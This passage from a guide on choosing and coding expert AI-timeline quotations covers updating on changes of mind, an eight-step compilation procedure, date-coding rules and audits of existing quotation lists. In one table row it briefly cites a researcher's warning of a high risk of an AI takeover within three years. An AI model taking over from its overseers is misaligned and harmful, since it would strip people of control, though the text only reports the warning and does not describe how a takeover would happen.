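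In 2023, Hinton's revision, Bengio's revision and the thirteen-year shift in the AI Impacts survey were all reactions to GPT-4. A reader who has already allowed for GPT-4 shouldn't add its full effect again for each prominent researcher who revised an estimate in response.

Reporters also like to write about experts who have changed their minds, and seldom write about those who haven't. This can favour later dates as well as earlier ones, since the press also covered Kokotajlo's move to a later date. A Forecasting Research Institute survey shows how misleading such stories can be. It asked 264 panelists twice how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. A journalist could have found around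 40 panelists for an article about experts expecting more from AI, or nearly 30 for one about experts expecting less.

Conversion stories can persuade people. Lyons and colleagues showed 727 American adults one of three video excerpts in which Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had once opposed genetically modified crops, argued for them. The versions that mentioned his change of mind shifted attitudes more than the one that didn't. Viewers of those versions found his arguments stronger but didn't find him more credible. The experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy, and someone who had turned against the crops might have been just as persuasive.

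A change of mind therefore deserves extra weight only when the speaker can name the evidence behind it and the reader hasn't already counted that evidence. Hinton did name his evidence, explaining what the new models could do that he hadn't expected. But readers have mostly counted it by now, since anyone can use far better models than GPT-4. His reversal still shows that the progress surprised someone who had worked on neural networks for decades. It is also a reason to treat his date as uncertain, because an estimate that moved by decades in a few months could move again.

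### What one quotation can prove

An accurate, correctly dated quotation proves that a qualified person holds a view, or at least professes it in public. That is enough to refute a claim that nobody does. Hinton's remark of November 2026 refutes the claim that no serious researcher expects human-level AI within ten years, and Ng's estimate of "decades" refutes the claim that every serious researcher now expects it within a few years.

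A quotation used as a counterexample is just as valid if the writer searched a thousand researchers to find it. But the quotation has to match the claim. Huang's "AGI has arrived" can't refute "no serious researcher thinks machines have matched the human mind", because he wasn't talking about that, and he runs a chip company.

A single quotation can't refute the claim that hardly any researchers hold a view, and even fifty might not. If only 1% of the 18,459 researchers AI Impacts could reach in 2023 held the view, there would still be about 185 people to quote. For the same reason, a single quotation can't support "experts believe", "a growing number of researchers" or "the field is coming round".

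### When the argument matters more than the date

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a belief. Sometimes listeners can see for themselves that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Otherwise, they may only be able to judge how well the expert argues and infer from this who knows more.

An argument that readers can check deserves more weight than the predicted date. For example, a reader can look up the measurements behind Bengio's trend in task length, decide how long the trend is likely to last, and arrive at a different date from his. Selection can still mislead a reader who sees only one side's arguments, because even a false theory has some good evidence in its favour.

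It is easier to judge how much a forecast should change an estimate when the forecaster publishes their working. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues said that their timelines had hardly changed but that they felt somewhat more confident, because their model and evidence had improved. A news story about the date alone would have left out these improvements, which a careful reader could examine in detail.

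Many arguments about AI are too technical for an outsider to check. Few readers can tell, for example, whether Sutskever is right that larger models won't learn to generalise as people do. Goldman suggests watching whether each side answers the other's points, and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating. By that standard neither side is clearly ahead on Ng's timeline, since Amodei has a reply to only one of Ng's two objections.

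The bare date matters more when the speaker, like Hassabis, has seen unreleased systems and can't describe them in public.

Reasons also help when ten experts agree. A reader who has only their dates must guess how much evidence they share and give each of them less weight accordingly. If all ten explain that they are extrapolating the growth in task length, the reader can count that trend once and look for any other evidence they offer. Similarly, a reader who has already changed an estimate because of Bengio's argument shouldn't change it again because Bengio says "about five years".

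## Compiling quotations that represent expert opinion

A writer who wants quotations to show what experts think should choose the people first and read their opinions afterwards. Searching for "AGI predictions" finds the opinions first, and mostly from people who like to make predictions. The procedure below takes longer but makes it much harder for the writer to bias the result, even by accident.

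### Eight steps

1. Define the population. "AI experts" could mean company heads, academic researchers or people who forecast for a living. 80,000 Hours reviews such groups separately, and found the leaders of AI companies giving AGI two to five years. A writer who mixes the groups can get almost any average by changing the proportions.
2. Choose names by a rule that ignores their views. Müller and Bostrom's list of the 100 most-cited living AI authors is a good model. Open Philanthropy preferred it to surveys of people who had attended a particular conference or whom Robin Hanson happened to ask. Citation counts favour older researchers and crowded subfields, but nobody gets onto the list by predicting AGI.
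3. Fix a date window before searching, and apply it to the day the person spoke.
4. Search for every name in the same way, and keep each person's latest statement about timing.
5. Record "not by then" as well as "by then".
6. Keep the people who give no date.
7. Put the event in its own column. One paper in the MIRI dataset predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala warn that only a careful reading of it will show what would count as one.
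8. Publish the whole list, including the people you didn't quote.

The third step would have prevented an old remark from being presented as news. On 3 October 2026, TechRadar published *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), which featured his 2024 complaint about OpenAI. Nine days later, Voss used the complaint in the article about Kokotajlo, along with a remark by Gary Marcus from January 2025, a survey from March 2025, a hardware researcher's prediction from December 2025 and Kokotajlo's supposed revision from January 2026. A six-month window would have excluded all five.

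Keeping only each speaker's latest statement protects speakers as well as readers. The MIRI dataset includes a 2007 prediction by Stuart Armstrong that AI would arrive in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong confirms that he counted this prediction in his analysis and says he no longer stands by the date.

The sixth step is the easiest to skip, since a writer has nothing to quote from a researcher who hasn't given a date. Suppose 40 researchers on a list of 100 have given a date, and 30 of them expect human-level AI within ten years. That is 75% of those who gave a date, but the share of the whole list could be anything from 30% to 90%, depending on what the other 60 think. If 20 of the 60 answer an email, and 5 of those expect it within ten years, the range narrows to between 35% and 75%. A writer who had deleted the names without dates would have reported 75% without knowing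 that the share of the whole list could be very different.

Publishing the list lets other people find mistakes. In *2025 in ai predictions*, the blogger jessicata collected dozens of dated forecasts and listed one by the research group Forethought under 2035. A reader asked where that year came from. Forethought had predicted a century of progress in the ten years after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is, not in the ten years after 2025. The blogger, who had misread the prediction, replaced the entry.

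### Turning sentences into years

A list of sentences has no median until somebody converts each one into a year, and two groups have published rules for doing this.

Armstrong and Sotala reduce each statement to one date. If the speaker gives a range, they take the midpoint and round down. If the speaker gives a year with a 50% chance, they take that year. If the speaker gives a date only for AI weaker or stronger than human-level, they use that date without correcting it, because the two kinds were about equally common in their data. For a phrase such as "within thirty years", Armstrong read the surrounding text to decide whether it meant a range or a deadline.

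AI Impacts records up to two dates from each statement: the earliest year for which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the latest year for which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist.

Three real statements show the difference:

- In August 2023, Bengio expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.
- In 2025, Sam Altman said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term."
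- In 2025, Ege Erdil gave the full automation of remote work within ten years a chance of only about 30%.

Bengio's range is 2028 to 2043, with a midpoint of 2035.5, so Armstrong and Sotala's rule gives 2035. Because he is 90% confident in that range, AI Impacts' rule counts AI as improbable until 2028 and probable from 2043.

The presidential term Altman meant began in January 2025 and ends in January 2029. Under Armstrong and Sotala's method, the date of his prediction is 2027 if his remark describes a range and 2029 if it describes a deadline. Under AI Impacts' rule, his remark counts as a prediction that AGI is probable from 2029. There is no date for when he thought AGI was still unlikely, because he didn't suggest one.

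Erdil's statement doesn't fit Armstrong and Sotala's rule, which covers a 50% chance but not a 30% one. Apart from midpoints, Armstrong entered only years that the speaker had given, so he would have had to enter 2035 or leave Erdil out. The statement does fit AI Impacts' rule, under which it means that AI is improbable until 2035 and gives no date from which AI is probable.

| Speaker | Armstrong and Sotala's date | AI Impacts: probable from | AI Impacts: improbable until |
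|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 2035 | 2043 | 2028 |
| Altman | 2027 or 2029 | 2029 | None |
| Erdil | 2035 or nothing | None | 2035 |

Erdil thought full automation would more likely than not fail to arrive by the end of 2035, while Bengio gave a wide range with 2035 in the middle. Recording a single date for each can make them look as if they agree on 2035. It can also exaggerate differences. AI Impacts points out that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" could be recorded as fifty years apart, though they probably mean much the same.

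AI Impacts' two dates also mislead because each is only a limit. Someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 goes into the first column as 3000, even if they expect it in 2040. Someone who denies that AI will exist in 2050 goes into the second column as 2050, even if they think it just as unlikely in 2065. Dates in the first column therefore tend to be too late, and dates in the second too early. A reader who saw only Bengio's date of 2043 would take him for a sceptic.

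For a new collection, it seems best to keep the original sentence next to AI Impacts' two dates, and to use Armstrong and Sotala's midpoint only to list people in order. Whichever rule compilers prefer, they should choose it before reading the statements. Armstrong released a second copy of the data without his own dates so that others could code it independently. He asked them to settle their criteria in advance and to publish the results whether or not they matched his.

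### How researchers built and cleaned the MIRI dataset

Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commissioned and paid for the original collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from the 1950s onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which only 95 included a timeline. The rest were other kinds of claims, such as that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Sotala sorted the predictions into categories, and Armstrong assigned the dates.

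AI Impacts then cleaned the 95. It removed:

- duplicates that had come from different sources
- results of large surveys that the compilers had entered as if each were one person's prediction
- repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart
- entries that didn't seem to be about general AI
- entries that somebody had gathered in a biased way, where it could not correct the bias.

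It also added predictions that the compilers had missed, so it must have deleted more than 30 entries to reach its total of 65. The deleted entries are still on a separate sheet, most with a reason for the deletion, and anyone who disagrees with one can restore it.

| Rule | Data | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala's single date | Original 95 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong and Sotala's single date | Cleaned 65 | 2030 | 2046 |
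| AI Impacts, probable from | Cleaned 65 | 2037 | 2067 |
| AI Impacts, improbable until | Cleaned 65 | 2033 | 2067 |

Cleaning the data did not change the median predicted date, but changing the coding rule moved it by up to seven years. The means are much later than the medians because a few people gave very distant dates, and AI Impacts calls its means "fairly meaningless".

The date window matters more than either. Under the "probable from" rule, the median is 2024 for statements made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. The overall median of 2037 describes neither period. Most of the difference arises because both groups expected roughly similar waits, and the earlier group was counting from an earlier date. A historian could sensibly compare the waits, but a journalist who wants to know what researchers think now should leave out the old statements. By that standard the whole dataset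 is too old. AI Impacts (2015) last updated its account of the dataset in December 2020.

### Checking the collections writers already use

Few journalists will compile their own quotations when they can copy from an existing list. Before using a list, they should check who is quoted, when each person spoke and what each was predicting.

AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* has ten entries covering twelve people. Four are well-known AI researchers (Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Legg), and most of the other eight are better known for work on AI safety or forecasting. Ng and Brooks are missing. The compilers fairly warn in a footnote that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to study its safety, but they don't say how much readers should adjust for this.

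All twelve statements date from 2024 or earlier, seven of them from 2023. Erdil is listed with a median of 2073, but by November 2026 he was giving 2040. The earlier figure was for transformative AI and the later one for full automation, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole 33-year gap. Five of the twelve people were predicting transformative AI, and the others were predicting AGI, human-level AI or superhuman intelligence.

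Two of the entries are also easy to misread. Andrew Critch gave AGI a 45% chance by the end of 2026, and Christiano gave transformative AI a 30% chance by 2033. Under AI Impacts' rule, those are years by which each man thought AI was less likely than not to arrive, but someone skimming for years would write them down as predicted arrival dates. The same mistake is possible with jessicata's list, where Erdil's 30% appears under the heading 2035.

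The French Center for AI Safety's online textbook has an appendix called *Expert Opinions*, which quotes fourteen "AI experts" on transformative AI. None of the quotations is dated. The list describes Joe Biden as the US president, so at least part of it is nearly two years old, and its academics include Alan Turing, who died in 1954. None of the quotations predicts when human-level AI will arrive. LeCun comes closest when he calls it a question of when and not if. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, mentions "the next five years or so", but he is talking about when society may have to consider a pause. Nearly all the other quotations are about danger, so the list could support an article about whether prominent people worry about AI, but the writer would still have to find the dates.

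*Timeline of AI timelines*, on Issa Rice's website, covers 1950 to November 2023 and mixes surveys with single remarks. The only individuals in it since 2010 are Bill Gates, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and Elon Musk, who appears twice, and none of them is an AI researcher. More seriously, its column of predicted years mixes dates for different probabilities, so their average would be meaningless. Four of the entries come from a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. One of these, 2026, is the year by which non-experts saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while 2060, 2109 and 2118 are the years by which different groups saw a 90% chance. The column also includes 50% dates.

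The timeline handles denials well in one place. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, polled fellows of the main American AI society about superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never come. The timeline gives the predicted year as ">2041", which at least reflects the sceptics' answers. Unlike a mean, a median can include "never", because "never" counts as later than every date.

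A stricter collection can still be unrepresentative. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts changes in forecasts up to April 2026. It includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts with similar definitions, although the author concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The statements are recent and come with medians and ranges, which fixes much of what is wrong with the other lists. But only thirteen people are included. Nearly all of them forecast AI habitually, and only three (Amodei, Hassabis and Bengio) are among the ten researchers in this report's first table. A researcher who thinks nobody can date AGI could never qualify. The author prefers these people because they seem to have the best track records, which is a good reason to consult them about when AI will arrive, but not to treat them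 as typical experts.

### Choosing three quotations from ten

Suppose that in December 2026 a journalist has room for three quotations in a short article, and has already collected these ten statements.

| Speaker | Said | Statement, in brief | Years implied for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | High risk of an AI takeover within three years | None |
| Hinton | November 2026 | AI smarter than people, perhaps within ten years | By 2036 |
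| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2028–2029 |
| Ng | September 2026 | Extinction warnings are mostly science fiction | None |
| Ng | February 2026 | AGI is decades away | 2046 or later |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI possibly in one to two years, possibly much longer | Too vague to code |
| Legg | December 2025 | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | 2028 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Five to twenty years | 2030–2045 |
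| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade | About 2035 |
| Chollet | 2024 | OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years | None |

The journalist didn't choose these nine people by a neutral rule, so a selection from the table can represent the views in the table but not those of experts in general.

Limiting the list to an eighteen-month window excludes Chollet. Christiano stays on the list as someone who gave no arrival date, since the warning Field reported doesn't include one. Amodei is also listed as giving no date.

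Ng's latest statement about timing is the one from February. Choosing his latest remark on AI instead would replace "decades" with his September interview, which was about extinction, and leave his entry without a date. In 2023, according to Constantin, he put the risk of extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. Legg's entry is out of date, because by late November 2026 he had raised his estimate to 65% from the 50% that The Decoder reported.

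Six people with usable dates remain. Ordered from earliest to latest predicted date, they form three pairs: Legg and Hassabis, Karpathy and Hinton, then Sutskever and Ng. The pairs are the same whether Hinton's "within ten years" counts as a deadline of 2036 or as a range centered on 2031.

Picking three of the six at random would be fair but risky. Even in a large field that is evenly split between two views, three people chosen at random will all hold the same view a quarter of the time. It's safer to take one person from each pair, using a tie-break that has nothing to do with their opinions. Alphabetical order gives Hassabis, Hinton and Ng, and the journalist could introduce them like this:

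> Of six prominent AI researchers who have given a timeline since mid-2025, two expect human-level AI before 2030, two expect it within about ten years, and two say it could take twenty years or more. We quote one from each pair.

The sentence gives the number of people, the period and how the people were chosen, and it uses "prominent AI researchers" instead of "experts". If there is space for another sentence, it should report that in the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Otherwise readers may think that a third of the field expects AGI before 2030.

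Each quotation should also keep its original wording. Hinton said in *The Telegraph* that AI would "maybe" be smarter than people within ten years, and Sanganee translated the remark into Danish. An English-speaking journalist should quote the English original and keep the "maybe".

Suppose the journalist picks Christiano, Hassabis and Legg from the same table and introduces them with "Leading AI researchers say we have less than three years." The quotations are accurate and recent, and the three men are well qualified. But Christiano was talking about a takeover, Legg gave a probability, and the selection leaves out the four people who gave later dates. A journalist who preferred the opposite story could choose Chollet, Karpathy and Ng's September remark, and write that experts are becoming more doubtful about AGI. One of those statements is two years old, another predicts AGI in about a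 decade, and the third is about extinction. An editor could catch either selection by asking to see the other seven statements.
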